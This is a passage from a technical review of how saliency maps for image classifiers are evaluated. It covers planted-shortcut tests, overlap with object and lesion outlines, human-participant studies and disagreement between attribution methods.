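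Knowing where the evidence is does not show how the classifier uses it. A classifier may need only one corner of the shape, and a map that marked only that corner would be right. Such a map can score well on mass accuracy but not on precision. Suppressors are a bigger problem. The earlier classifier x₁ − x₂ used its second pixel to remove background brightness, and its map for the image (4, 3) was (4, −3). Only the first pixel contains class information, so the mass accuracy, using absolute values, is 4/7, or 57%. A map that left out the second pixel would score 100% despite omitting half of the calculation.

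The test with grids of photographs, described earlier for B-cos networks, can penalise a faithful map if the classifier mixes evidence from several photographs. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* avoids this by using a network that processes each photograph separately and connects the class score to only one of them, so any value the map assigns to the other photographs is an error. However, this network is artificial, because it doesn't mix evidence across the image as ordinary classifiers do.

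In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) altered the training data instead. They reassigned the labels of natural images so that the original content no longer predicted the labels, then added a visible manipulation that did. A network with high accuracy must therefore have used the manipulation. This guarantee is stronger than in most tests, but it applies to the network's decisions as a whole. If only one class has a watermark, the network can recognise the other class by the watermark's absence, and it is unclear where a map should show that.

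Schinagl and colleagues tested their trained explainer by planting a shortcut in a classifier. They added a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses and trained the classifier further on them, after which it recognised all the sunglasses photographs with circles. The explainer had learned from the original classifier, and its first maps marked ordinary features of sunglasses. After a few more training steps on an individual photograph, using the altered classifier, its map marked the circle instead. The examples show that a trained explainer's maps can fail to reflect a change in the classifier until the explainer is updated.

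Planted evidence is often simpler than natural evidence, so a method that finds a white circle may still miss a subtle texture. In the hospital tag experiments described earlier, maps also made the opposite error, marking tags that the classifier hardly used.

### Overlap with objects and lesions

Many papers compare maps with outlines that people have drawn around objects or lesions. Unlike a planted-evidence test, this comparison doesn't establish that the classifier uses what is inside the outline. For the horse classifier that relied on copyright tags, a faithful map would score poorly because it overlaps little with the horse, while a program that outlines horses without using the classifier would get a perfect score.

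Schinagl and colleagues show how far overlap can diverge from a removal test. For the transformer ViT-B/32, they measured how well each map separated the object from the background, and the difference between the map's insertion and deletion scores. Higher is better for both measures.

| Method | Agreement with object outlines | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|
| MDA | 0.796 | 0.397 |
| Learn to Rank | 0.790 | 0.418 |
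| TIS | 0.705 | 0.439 |

The two orders are exactly opposite. Schinagl and colleagues present the object test as evidence that their explainer has learned more than how to do well in removal tests. The test shows that the maps follow objects, but not that the classifier relies on them.

The same applies to medical images, including the overlap between E-maps and the regions that radiologists had marked. Trędowicz and colleagues, who also applied SEAMS to photographs of premature babies' retinas, treat the two kinds of test as complementary. A removal test checks whether the marked pixels affect the prediction, and a doctor can judge whether they show anything medically relevant. If a map does well on the removal test but the doctor finds little of medical relevance in the marked pixels, the fault may lie with the classifier, and a user would want to know that. Choosing a method for its overlap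 with lesions might hide the fault.

### Tests with people

A faithful map may still not help people. To test whether it does, a study can give participants a task and compare their performance with and without maps. This is a better test than asking which of two maps looks better, because people tend to prefer a map that matches what they themselves see in the image.

One such task is to predict the classifier's answers. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) showed participants example images with the network's answers and asked them to predict its answers for new images. Participants who saw maps from layer-wise relevance propagation were right about 61% of the time, compared with about 55% without the maps. The maps helped participants notice some of the features that the network responded to, but knowing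 these features only helped them predict its answers to a limited extent.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether maps help people catch errors. Participants saw the classifier's label for an image and decided whether it was correct. Overall, maps were no more effective than showing participants similar training images. On a harder task with dog breeds, participants with maps did worse than the classifier on its own. Automatic measures of map quality correlated poorly with how well participants did.

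In the earlier experiment with planted shortcuts in dog-breed classifiers, SmoothGrad maps made participants somewhat more doubtful of the faulty classifier. These participants judged a whole classifier, whereas those in the study by Nguyen and colleagues judged individual answers. Maps may be better suited to judging a whole classifier, because a shortcut can appear in many images and the map for a single wrong answer may look ordinary.

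The more recent work on SEAMS, MambaLIFT, Learn to Rank and AgroVisNet relies on automatic tests and visual inspection. It doesn't measure whether the maps help anyone, although AgroVisNet is designed for farmers' phones.

### When methods and tests disagree

Krishna and colleagues found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between methods and named this the disagreement problem. They found that practitioners often resolve disagreements with ad hoc rules. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Results for one network may not hold for another, because someone can alter a classifier so that its maps are misleading but its outputs stay almost the same.

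Some of these conflicts disappear once researchers say what they want to know. Deleting the top pixels tests whether the classifier needs them, and keeping only those pixels tests whether they are enough. Researchers who report one of these results as "faithfulness" leave out what they measured, and can choose the more flattering test afterwards. Kakati and Puhan guarded against this by naming the average colour as their main replacement in advance and fixing all settings on separate images. They also reported the blurred version, even though it removed most of their method's lead.
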